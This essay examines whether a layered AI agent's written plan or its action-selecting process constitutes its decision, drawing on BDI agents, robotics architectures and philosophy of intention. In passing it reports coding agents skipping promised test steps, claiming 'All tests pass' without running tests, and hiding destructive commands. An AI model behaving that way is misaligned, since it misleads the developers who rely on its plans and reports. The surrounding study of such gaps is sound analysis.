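# Is an AI agent's stated plan its decision when lower-level processes select its actions?

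## What is in dispute when an agent says one thing and does another?

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents write out a plan before they start. When an agent's actions depart from its plan, the question is whether it decided on what it wrote or on what it did. The same question comes up about people who say they will do something and then don't. It is sharper for AI agents because in many of them one process produces the plan and a different process picks each action.

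Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads input and works out its structure. The agent writes a four-step plan: reproduce the bug, edit the parser, run tests to check that the code still behaves as it should, and commit the change, which saves it to the project's history. The agent reproduces the bug and edits the parser, but then commits the change without running the tests.

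The four written steps are the agent's *stated plan*, and the part or stage of the agent that produced them is its *planner*. An *action* is something the agent performs, such as the edit or the commit, and the *executor* is the part or stage that selects each action. An agent whose planner and executor are distinct is a *layered agent*, and the mismatch over the tests is a *plan-action gap*. These terms leave open what the agent decided. A *decision* is the event that settles what the agent will do, and at least two events in the example could qualify: writing the line "run the tests", and selecting the commit command when a test command was due.

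### How a language model becomes an agent

Most current coding agents are built around a language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. Without tools, the model can only respond with text, according to *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent. A tool is an operation, such as reading a file or running a command, that the model can request by writing text in a set format. A surrounding program, the harness, provides the tools and controls what text the model sees. The model, tools and harness together make up a *language agent*.

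Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Each action therefore begins as text that the model writes with the whole accumulated prompt as input.

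A plan is more text in the same prompt. The model may write it as ordinary prose or enter it through a plan tool, which Bolin lists among Codex's built-in tools. A programmer of AGCodex, which is derived from Codex, commented in the plan tool's source file, *plan_tool.rs*, that the main function "doesn't do anything useful" beyond giving the model a structured way to record its plan. The function passes the steps on for display to the user and returns "Plan updated" to the model. It doesn't check that a step took place before the agent marks it complete. The plan still stays in the prompt, where it can affect the next request, and a harness can give it more weight. In Codex, later prompts refer back to the plan when the tool is on, according to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, though the tool has been off by default since 31 August 2026.

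One model can be both planner and executor. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built agents in which a language model first produced a plan and then picked the actions one at a time. In one version, the executor had access to the plan but did not have to follow it. Other architectures restrict the executor more tightly.

The parser example is invented, but real agents skip steps in a similar way. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its standing instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. In one run, the agent spent three steps looking through the code, made its edit at the fourth, and submitted the work without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. The patch did not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues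 call this kind of plan "only advisory and without enforcement". However, SWE-agent's plan came from the people who wrote its instructions, so the run is evidence about how agents follow plans in general, and only indirectly about whether an agent keeps to its own plan.

### Four diagnoses

Anyone who looks only at what the parser agent did will find three actions: reproduce, edit, commit. At least four explanations fit that record.

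The plan may have settled that the tests would run and never been revised, but the executor failed to carry it out, much as someone who means to post a letter walks past the postbox. This could happen as file contents and error messages pile up in the prompt during a session, since Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan may then have less influence over each new choice. Harnesses also summarize long conversations, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when Claude Code does this.

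The agent may also have changed its mind. The plan was its decision until it came across a reason to reconsider, such as a fix that turned out to be one character long or tests that needed a database that was not running. Liu and colleagues found a pattern like this when SWE-agent ran on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. The agent tended to skip the reproduction step on easier problems, where the description often revealed where the bug was, and kept closer to its instructions on harder ones. It seems to have adjusted to circumstances, but the researchers inferred this from trends over many problems, and a fixed habit of treating easy-looking problems casually would produce the same trends.

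Another possibility is that the plan never guided the agent's choices. Language models learn from text about software, where a plan for fixing a bug normally looks like "reproduce, edit, test, commit". The model may have written that list because a plan was expected, and it may have made the same later choices without the list in its prompt. An agent's actions can therefore match a plan that had no influence on them. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from SWE-agent's instructions, the agents still followed much of the same workflow, which the models had probably learned in training. The plan did have some effect in those experiments, since all four models tested fixed fewer bugs without it.

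The remaining diagnosis is that the decision to commit untested code was made elsewhere in the system, outside both the written plan and the executor's choice of the next command. The model's internal activity may have fixed the course before the model wrote the plan, or another component may have intervened. In one of Claude Code's modes, a separate program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classes as risky. If a filter like that had blocked the test command, the tests would have gone unrun because of a choice that neither the planner nor the executor made. This diagnosis is compatible with an empty plan, since a plan may be empty because something else had already determined what the agent would do.

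Success at the task does not show which of these diagnoses is right, since the untested fix to the parser may work perfectly. Oota and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that fails may have strayed from a good plan or faithfully followed a bad one, and that its final score does not show which. Distinguishing a slip from a change of mind, or from an empty plan, requires closer study of the agent.

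### Three candidate answers

These diagnoses depend on assumptions about where decisions occur. Someone who calls the action a slip assumes that the plan had settled what to do, whereas calling the plan empty implies that writing it down was not enough to settle that. The underlying disagreement is about which event in a layered agent is the decision.

1. The plan is the decision. The agent decided to run the tests when it wrote that it would, and what came later was a failure to do what it had decided, or else a fresh decision to do something different.

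2. The decision is whatever selects the action. The agent decided when the executor picked the commit command. The plan was at most a forecast, or one input among others.

3. It depends on the causal role that the plan plays. If the plan closed the question of what to do and went on to guide the executor, it was the decision. If it had no such effect, it was a description of a course of action that the agent had not decided on.

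Ordinary ways of talking about agents don't settle whether the decision is the stated plan or the lower-level selection of actions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists several capacities that a system can have to different degrees. It defines decision-making as the capacity to select and initiate behaviour, and planning as the capacity to formulate and carry out sequences of actions over time. Read strictly, the first definition places the decision in the lower-level process that selects the actions. But the second counts carrying out a plan as part of planning, so an agent that wrote excellent plans and ignored them would rate poorly as a planner.

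On the standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, behaviour is an intentional action when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Many philosophers now also give intentions a role of their own in starting and guiding what a person does. Whether a line of text in a prompt could be an intention, or express one, depends on what an intention has to do, and theories differ on that.

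Each answer also has a case it doesn't handle well. If the plan is the decision, a silent change of mind is hard to explain, because no revised plan exists to be the new decision. If the decision is whatever selects the action, it is hard to say what would count as a slip. On this view, the executor selected the commit, so the agent decided to commit and nothing went wrong. It is also unclear which selection counts, since the model writes the command, the harness runs it, and a filter or a person may have to approve it in between. Anthropic stipulates that in its own guide "Claude decides" refers to the model doing the reasoning. The causal-role answer allows for both slips and changes of mind, but applying it requires facts that nobody can learn from the plan or the list of actions. It may also imply that only part of a plan was a decision, for example if the line "edit the parser" guided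 the executor but the line "run the tests" had no effect.

### Why the answer matters

Whether the agent behaved reasonably depends on what it decided. If it decided to run the tests and then did not, it failed to follow through, and the executor needs repair. If it decided to commit without testing, it acted on its decision, and the question is whether skipping the tests was sensible given the size of the fix and the harm a mistake could do. If the plan was empty, the agent was not inconsistent, though its text was misleading. A departure from the plan is not a fault in itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with action logs from 2,646 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

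People also rely on what agents write. Claude Code has a mode in which it explores a project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A developer who approves the plan and turns to other work treats it as settling what the agent will do. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned on average 27.7% of the steps they had stated. This figure may be too high, because a language model extracted the steps, and about a fifth of those the researchers checked by hand were not really in the agent's text. It may also be too low, because the researchers sorted all steps into six broad types, putting test runs and other commands in the same one, so a gap like the parser agent's could be missed.

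The report an agent writes afterwards does not reliably make up for this. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and had never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more the sequence in its report resembled the plan instead of the actions. Part of that link comes from how they measured it. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log of its actions contains the plan, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log.

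Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions against records of the work. They counted false or unsupported claims of every kind about the work and found at least one in 37.24% of the reports. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, looked for fewer kinds of misreporting and found less of it. That study ran 14 agent set-ups 18 times each on small projects with one-line instructions, and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Most set-ups never did any of these, but Google's Gemini CLI did so in five runs and Claude Code in two. Short tasks leave an agent less to misreport, which may explain some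 of the difference between the studies.

Who or what acted is also in dispute. *Acting with AI* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, observes that when a process involving a person and an AI system causes harm, courts must work out who did what, who authorized what and where the plan went wrong. It argues that courts cannot get the answer from inside the neural network, because the science of reading such networks is too immature to serve as evidence. It draws instead on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that plans are structures that govern conduct over time. Such an approach gives plans legal weight, and it would go wrong if the plan had not governed any conduct.

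Saying that the executor decided also raises a difficulty, because people normally say that a whole agent decides, not one of its components. The philosopher Alfred Mele made a similar objection in a debate about human action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Some theorists had looked for a mental attitude, such as a certain desire, that could play the role of the agent. Mele replied that desires don't deliberate, decide or act as agents do.

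Responsibility also depends on how one describes the action. In an example from the same encyclopedia, someone intentionally turns on a light and thereby unintentionally alerts a burglar. If the parser agent has intentions at all, it may have intentionally made the commit. Whether it also intentionally committed untested code depends on which event, if any, settled that the tests would not run.

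## How does a layered agent get from a plan to an action?

In the parser example, the line "run the tests" could have settled what the agent did next only if its builders had connected the plan to the part that picks actions in a way that allowed this. In some agents, a program takes the next step from the plan and the executor can only carry it out. In others, the executor can read the plan and still choose a different action. Builders of robots and software agents have tried most of the possible arrangements since the 1980s, and builders of language agents have revived several of them.

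*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the approach that dominated robotics until about 1985. A sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan much as a computer runs a program. Information flowed only in that direction. The plan completely determined what the robot did, and the robot had no good way to abandon it. If the world changed during planning, or a step turned out differently than expected, the robot continued with steps that no longer fitted. Gat calls one result "running researcher syndrome," because somebody had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

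### Intentions that a program stores and drops

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems give an agent rules for when to keep a plan and when to drop it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketched the idea and distinguished the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it merely knows. A recipe is a kind of belief about what would work. By that standard, a list reading "reproduce, edit, test, commit" is only a recipe until the agent adopts it.

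In their design, an adopted plan gives the agent problems to solve. An agent that plans to buy a book has to work out how to reach the shop and how to pay, though it can leave both questions for later. Existing plans also limit what the agent considers, because a "compatibility filter" removes conflicting options before the agent spends time weighing them. A "filter override" still sends a conflicting option on for consideration if it meets certain preset conditions.

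Bratman and his co-authors illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal. In one scenario, Rosie arrives to find that only the contrast control is wrong. Adjusting it conflicts with the plan, but is so much cheaper than replacing the tube that the override triggers, and Rosie reconsiders and changes the plan. In another, Rosie comes across a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought. The override does not trigger, so Rosie fits the original tube, even though it would have switched if it had thought about it. That can still be good design, because the better tube's benefit might not have justified the effort of thinking about it.

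Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the idea into a program. Their agent has a data structure for its beliefs, another for its desires (the objectives it might pursue), another for its intentions, and a queue of events. It repeats this cycle:

1. Read the event queue and list the available options.
2. Deliberate, select some of the options and add them to the intentions.
3. If the intentions include an action to perform now, perform it.
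4. Add new events from outside to the queue.
5. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has achieved.
6. Drop desires that are impossible and intentions that the agent can no longer carry out.

An intention therefore enters the agent's memory at step 2 and leaves it at step 5 or 6. In the versions engineers used on real tasks, each intention was a stack of plans. If a plan contained a subgoal such as "check the fix", the program looked in its library for a plan to achieve it and put that plan on top of the stack. When the top plan finished, the one underneath resumed.

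The executor has to follow the plan because step 3 takes its action only from the stored intentions. If the parser agent worked this way and its plan put "run the tests" before "commit", it could not commit until it had run the tests or the program had removed that step. Removing the step would change the data structure, so a developer who logged the changes could tell a revised plan from an execution error.

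The designer chooses how firmly the agent holds its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent lets both beliefs and desires change. Rao and Georgeff do not recommend one type for every purpose. They argue for some commitment because choosing afresh whenever circumstances change, as classical decision theory requires, can take up the time the agent needs for acting. But an agent that runs its plan to the end regardless, as an ordinary computer program does, can be left pursuing something pointless.

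OASIS, an air-traffic system trialled at Sydney airport, took a middle course. One component chose a landing order and kept to it until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it replan.

### Robots with little or no plan to follow

Brooks (1986) took nearly the opposite approach in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, building the controller from layers that each produce a complete behaviour, a design he called a subsumption architecture. The bottom layer keeps the robot away from objects, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore by heading for distant places. Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A higher layer takes control by *suppression*, in which its message replaces the normal input to a lower module for a fixed time,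 or by *inhibition*, in which it blocks a lower module's output. There is no central controller, and the lower layers keep running whatever the higher ones do.

With only the bottom two layers running, the robot has no plan. Every ten seconds or so, a module called Wander generates a new heading. Another, called Avoid, treats the heading as a pull and each obstacle that the sonar detects as a push, adds up these forces, and sends the resulting direction towards the motors. The third layer adds something closer to a planner. Its Pathplan module stores a goal as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, and sends out headings that replace the random ones. These headings still pass through Avoid, which may alter them, so Pathplan cannot steer the robot into an obstacle.

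It can be hard to find a decision in such a robot. Faulty sonar readings sometimes gave it a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would approach until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost cancelled out. The remaining force was then below the minimum Avoid needed to act, so Avoid issued no heading and the robot stopped, although no module had selected stopping. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and began a search for a new goal. If a decision is whatever determines what the robot does, the decision to stop was the combined force falling below Avoid's minimum.

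Subsumption robots moved quickly while planning robots were still computing, but Gat argues that subsumption soon reached a limit. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, searched offices for soda cans, and Gat found no record of it completing a retrieval without a mistake. Higher layers also interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force engineers to redesign the whole controller.

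At least three research groups independently arrived at a three-layer compromise. In Gat's terms, a *controller* runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. A *sequencer* picks which loop should run and keeps a record of what has happened. A *deliberator* does slow work that involves prediction, such as planning a route. Gat also wanted the controller's routines to detect their own failures so that the layers above could respond. The plan tool in AGCodex has no such check.

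The deliberator can be connected to the sequencer in two ways, which give the plan very different authority. In the 3T design, the deliberator produces plans and the sequencer executes them. In Gat's own design, ATLANTIS, the sequencer sends the deliberator specific queries, so the deliberator has a more advisory role, although the sequencer can also request a complete plan and execute it. We therefore cannot tell whether a deliberator directs an agent's actions just from knowing that the agent has one.

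One of Gat's robots, Alfred, entered a 1993 contest to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred's sequencer made it follow walls and recorded its turns. Its deliberator matched the turns against a map and planned paths, and its controller stopped the robot whenever an obstacle came too close, regardless of the planned path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. In another event, it had to escape from an office through one of three possible doors. The sequencer tried the doors in turn, without planning, and Alfred came second.

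### Plans as programs and plans as communication

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and Chapman describe these designers' disagreement in general terms. On the "plan-as-program" view, a clever planner gives a list of actions to a mechanical executor, which performs them, monitors the conditions the planner specified, and returns control to the planner if it gets into trouble. On the "plan-as-communication" view, using a plan is like following another person's instructions. The agent has to work out what the instructions mean in its current situation, and treats them as one resource among others each time it decides what to do.

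Agre and Chapman reject the program view, partly because no planner can foresee everything that might matter. Someone going to the kitchen to fetch a pen may meet a problem, such as a closed door, or an opportunity, such as a pen on a desk just outside. A mechanical executor will walk past that pen unless the plan includes it. They also note that an instruction such as "put A on B" assumes the executor knows which objects A and B are, which is easy with labelled blocks but much harder with luggage at an airport.

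Both problems call for an executor with more knowledge and judgment. But an executor that can judge what a step means in a new situation can probably also judge that the step is unnecessary, which gives it a reason to depart from the plan. Language models have some of this ability, so a language agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

Agre and Chapman's program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. At each moment it works out what to do next, taking some account of what may happen, but it follows no plan. This is good evidence that organized, goal-directed behaviour does not require a plan. It is weaker evidence about tasks like repairing software. In Pengi's game, the next useful move depends largely on what is visible on the board, but an agent looking at a file it has edited may see no sign that it has not run the tests.

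In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the detail because travellers can look at the ground, but they have to match the map to the ground as they go. In the same way, people connect a plan to their circumstances when they use it. The plan doesn't explain how they do this, so Suchman argues that to cite plans and goals as what determines rational action is to "simply re-state the problem".

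This claim is plausible for people, but it does not hold for every machine. In a BDI system, the stored plan does determine the next action, because programmers wrote the system that way. Agre and Chapman themselves were unsure whether robots and people must use plans in the same way.

Suchman also recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they took to be a counsellor, who answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more and reconsidered, or had some deeper purpose. Someone who reads an agent's log alongside its plan could just as easily find signs of the plan in actions it never influenced.

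### Skills that run until they stop

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from numerical rewards, has an exact way of describing a choice that covers many actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the standard definition in 1999, in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*. A *skill* (they called it an "option") has three parts:

- a set of start states, which are the situations in which the agent may call the skill;
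- an internal policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation while the skill runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the skill ends in each situation it reaches.

A skill for leaving a room might start anywhere in the room, steer the robot towards the door, and stop once it is in the corridor.

The higher level chooses among skills by their value. For a skill $k$ in a situation $s$, the best achievable value satisfies

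$$Q(s,k) = r(s,k) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,k)\,\max_{k'} Q(s',k')$$

Here $r(s,k)$ is the total reward the agent expects while the skill runs. $p(s' \mid s,k)$ is the probability that the skill ends in situation $s'$, reduced more the longer the skill takes to get there, because later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of the best skill the agent could call next. The higher level can make this calculation without information about the individual movements, because it needs only the skill's expected reward and where and when the skill is likely to end.

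Once the agent has called a skill, the skill's internal policy selects every action until the stopping rule ends the skill. Sutton, Precup and Singh also considered interruption, in which the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again. Suppose a robot loses one point for each step and is heading for its goal by way of a landmark. Continuing would take 12 more steps, a value of −12, while switching now to a different skill would take 9, a value of −9, so the robot should switch. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that interrupting whenever continuing has the lower value never makes the overall result worse, provided the values are correct.

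This result seems to conflict with Rao and Georgeff's case for commitment because the two rest on different assumptions. The proof assumes that the comparison takes no time. Rao and Georgeff assume that the world may change while an agent reconsiders, so the agent can do better by not making the comparison at every step.

When the higher level calls a skill, the lower level follows that skill's internal policy, whatever the skill is labelled. If a programmer labels a skill "run the tests" but its policy only opens the test files, the lower level will execute the skill that was called every time without running the tests.

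### Language agents with and without a binding plan

Oota and colleagues compared three ways of building a language agent, keeping the underlying model and the available actions the same. The simplest version, known as ReAct, has no explicit plan, only the usual loop of actions and results. The next version runs the same loop with a plan added to the prompt. They call this plan "declared but unenforced". On three of their four benchmarks, most runs failed to complete the declared steps in order.

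In the remaining version, the plan's form determines which program runs the agent. The model declares one of four kinds of plan, and a fixed rule, with no further judgment by the model, sends the task to the matching executor:

- A *predefined* plan runs from start to finish with no replanning.
- A *sequential* plan runs one step at a time, and the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result.
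- A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, which a coordinating process hands out to workers.
- A *search* plan is really several candidate plans. The agent executes each one separately, and a judge then picks the most promising run.

These executors differ in what they commit the agent to. A predefined plan fixes the whole course of action in advance, while a sequential plan fixes only the current step. With search, the agent chooses a plan only after trying all the candidates, so no candidate could have been its final decision when the model wrote it.

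Even the strictest of these executors does not guarantee that a step gets done. Oota and colleagues treat the program's records as guaranteeing the order of steps in the routed versions, but they measure experimentally whether the actions completed the steps. The program can ensure that the "run the tests" stage comes before the "commit" stage, but the model still chooses what to do within the test stage, and it might only read the test files.

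Acting one step at a time lets an agent respond to what it finds, but agents do not always do this well. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) set tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model. When systems wrote a complete plan in advance, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step through tools, none solved more than 40%. The environment does not explain the lower score, because a step-by-step agent could have retrieved the task description, written a full plan and then performed it. The agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, and most failed runs ended with an action that was not allowed in that state. A single disallowed action ended the run, which is harsher than most software work, where a failed command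 usually just returns an error.

The same experiments included tasks that no plan could solve, and the systems recognized these in under 10% of runs. The BDI cycle has a step that drops whatever the program has worked out to be impossible. A plain ReAct loop has no such step, so the agent may keep going until it runs out of budget.

In many language agents, one neural network writes both the plan and the actions. Oota and colleagues used the same model for both unless they specified otherwise. "Planner" and "executor" are then two stages of one process. The network runs first on a prompt that asks for a plan and later on a longer prompt that includes the plan, so no separate executor could depart from it. Using one network also makes it harder to detect a plan that has no effect on the actions, because the same learned tendencies can produce both the plan and the actions that match it.

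### Robot models that choose a subtask and then a movement

Many recent robots return to two distinct levels, with neural networks at both. A high-level policy reads the overall instruction and the camera images and writes a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot". A low-level policy turns the subtask into movements. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, describe the arrangement in words, and in symbols it amounts to

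$$p(g, a \mid \ell, o) = \pi_{\text{high}}(g \mid \ell, o)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid g, o)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $o$ is what the robot observes, $g$ is the subtask and $a$ is the movement. The probability of a subtask together with a movement is the probability that the high level picks the subtask, times the probability that the low level responds with that movement.

The equation does not guarantee that the subtask $g$ affects the action, since a low-level policy that reacted only to the images would also fit it. Chen and colleagues argue that existing low-level policies follow only a limited range of commands because the labels in their training data are repetitive and imprecise. They expanded about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands in several styles, including commands that specify small movements or positions in the image. A policy may fail to pick up an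 unfamiliar object by name but succeed when the command gives the object's position. A mismatch between subtask and movement can therefore occur because the low-level policy cannot follow the command as worded, rather than because of a slip or a change of mind.

Training can also weaken the link between plan and action. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues note in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) that developers usually train the language and the movements with separate objectives. In their own robot, the low-level policy learned from human-written subtasks but ran on subtasks that the high-level model generated. It also received the overall instruction, so it could act on the task while ignoring the subtask. In Chen and colleagues' design, the low-level policy cannot do this because it receives only the command.

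Wulff and colleagues tried to align the two levels by generating several pairs of subtask and movement, scoring how well each pair matched, and training on the best and worst. This training changed only the model that writes the subtasks. If the match improved afterwards, the high level might simply have learned to write subtasks that fit what the low level already does, so the improvement would not show that the low level was following subtasks more closely.

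Some robots use a lot of computation to choose a subtask. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, describe a system whose high-level policy, when its uncertainty is high, generates several candidate subtasks, predicts an image of the result of each, scores the results and then writes its final choice. They point out that better motor control cannot make up for a bad choice here, because "the robot may execute the wrong subtask perfectly". In such a case it seems natural to place the decision at the higher level. However, the high-level policy generates a subtask again at every inference step, and the low-level policy switches if the new one is different, so the subtask, unlike a BDI intention, stays in force only as long as the high level keeps producing it.

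### Three kinds of bond

These designs connect the executor to the plan in three main ways, which differ in what the designer can guarantee.

1. *Enforced.* A program takes the next step from the plan, and the executor can move on only when the step ends or a rule releases it. BDI systems work this way, as do the routed agents that Oota and colleagues built, at least as regards the order of steps.

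2. *Supplied as context.* The plan is among the inputs each time the executor picks an action, but the executor can pick something else. This covers a plan in a language agent's prompt and a subtask passed to a robot's low-level policy. The designer can guarantee that the executor receives the plan. How much difference the plan makes depends on what the executor has learned.

3. *Advisory.* The executor can act without receiving the plan at all. The sequencer in ATLANTIS may or may not ask for a plan. A language agent's plan also becomes advisory at best if the harness shows it to the user but drops it from the prompt when summarizing a long conversation.

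Usage varies: the SWE-agent plan that Liu and colleagues call "advisory" counts here as supplied as context.

One agent can combine several bonds between plan and action. In Brooks's robot, Pathplan's headings always replace the random ones but are only one input to obstacle avoidance. A harness for the parser agent could block the commit command until the tests had run, which would enforce one step of the plan and leave the other three as context. But the harness would block untested commits even if the plan had never mentioned tests, so its rule, rather than the plan, would determine when the agent could commit.

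## What makes a plan an intention and not just a description?

Even if a harness includes the line "run the tests" in every prompt, the line may only describe how bug fixes usually go. Human speech can be ambiguous in the same way, since "I'll call her tomorrow" can be a forecast, a hope or a decision. Michael Bratman gave the most detailed account of the difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the basis for the BDI systems. He identifies an intention by what it does between when someone forms it and when they act.

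### What an intention has to do

Suppose a student would like to play basketball this afternoon and would also like to finish an essay. The two desires compete until something decides between them. If the student *intends* to play, the competition is over. There is normally no need to weigh the matter again at three o'clock, and the student just goes. An intention settles a question that desires leave open. (Some decision theorists go further and treat intentions as the very things an agent chooses between.)

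The line "run the tests" may not settle anything for the parser agent. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the whole prompt, and the plan is only part of that prompt. No rule excludes the commit command. In this respect the line looks more like a desire, since an error message or a user's request to hurry could outweigh it. But a person's intention doesn't make other actions impossible either. If the line made the test command nearly certain across a wide range of circumstances, and the agent weighed testing against committing only when something unusual came up, it would be fair to say the line had settled the matter. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned, which nobody can tell from the plan's wording.

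An intention also rules out options that conflict with it, and Bratman and his co-authors designed a compatibility filter to do this. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman by way of the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, calls this a "screen" that new intentions have to pass. Committing the change right after the edit conflicts with a plan to test first, so a working filter would have removed that option. A developer can read the filter's code in a BDI system, but any filter in a language agent is part of what the model has learned. The early commit shows only that this option got through.

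Intentions also prompt means-end reasoning, since a partial plan leaves problems for the agent to solve and a description doesn't. Intentions can be quite vague. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of intending to buy a loaf of rye bread and maybe something else. Coding agents do a lot of this reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that these agents break a large objective into subgoals and try again when a plan fails. If the parser agent had looked up the project's test command and installed a missing library before it committed, the line "run the tests" would have served one function of an intention by prompting means-end reasoning, even though no test ever ran.

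Finally, an intention resists reconsideration, meaning that the agent doesn't reopen the question without a reason. Keeping a plan in the prompt doesn't ensure this, because the agent could reread the plan at every step and decide afresh, as someone might with a note on a fridge. A test database that won't start is a reason to reconsider, while a fix that turned out to be short may or may not be. Bratman judges reconsideration largely by the agent's general habits, so a single hasty commit doesn't prove that the agent never had the intention.

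The *Primer* lists a further role: agents track whether their attempts succeed. The plan tool in AGCodex leaves this tracking entirely to the model.

A plan can play some of these roles without playing the others. A line in a plan could set off a search for the test command but fail to keep the agent from considering the commit command. Bratman was describing people, in whom the roles usually go together, and his account does not specify how many of them a state can lack and still be an intention.

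### The shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

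The difference between an intention and a record is therefore whether the actions have to match the words or the words have to match the actions. If the parser agent's plan was an intention, the untested commit was the mistake, but if it was a description, the plan was wrong and the commit may have been fine. A description can also be about the future. Anscombe also contrasts "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention, with "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction. If the parser agent's plan was a prediction, the agent's only mistake was predicting that it would run the tests.

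The shopping list example works only if the mismatch between the list and what the man buys is itself the mistake. If the shop has no butter, he may have good reason to change the list even though he has shopped correctly. Whether an agent corrects its plan or its actions is therefore useful evidence of whether the plan is an intention, but that evidence needs careful interpretation.

Anscombe noticed that the list might be an order from the man's wife, in which case it would have the same relation to the basket as an intention of his own. So her contrast distinguishes intentions from records but not from instructions, and in a layered agent the planner's text may reach the executor as an instruction. SWE-agent's plan was an instruction, since its builders wrote it. An executor that ignores an instruction makes a mistake relative to it, even if the agent as a whole never intended to follow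 it. We still need Bratman's roles to find out whether the agent had adopted the plan.

### Intending without knowing

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. If she is right, an agent that can't reliably say what it is going to do seems unlikely to have intentions.

Donald Davidson's carbon copier is a counterexample to the view that intending to do something requires believing one will succeed. In his essay *Intending* (1978), someone writes heavily on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, but isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, the writer is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Bratman gives a similar case about the future, in which he might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go onto "automatic pilot" and may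 well ride past. If asked whether he will stop, he can honestly say that he doesn't know. Bratman's account requires an intention to fit with the agent's beliefs, which is weaker than requiring the agent to believe it will succeed.

The cyclist resembles a layered agent because he plans to stop at the shop, then leaves the riding to a routine that may run without using the plan. If he rides past the shop, most people would say that he intended to stop and forgot. A planner that cannot predict its executor may therefore still produce intentions, and a poor record of following plans does not by itself show that the plans were only descriptions. However, the copier's intention explains why he presses so hard, and the cyclist's intention would normally affect his behaviour too, for example by making him turn back once he remembered. A line in a plan that made no difference to anything the agent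 did, or would have done, has no comparable claim to be an intention.

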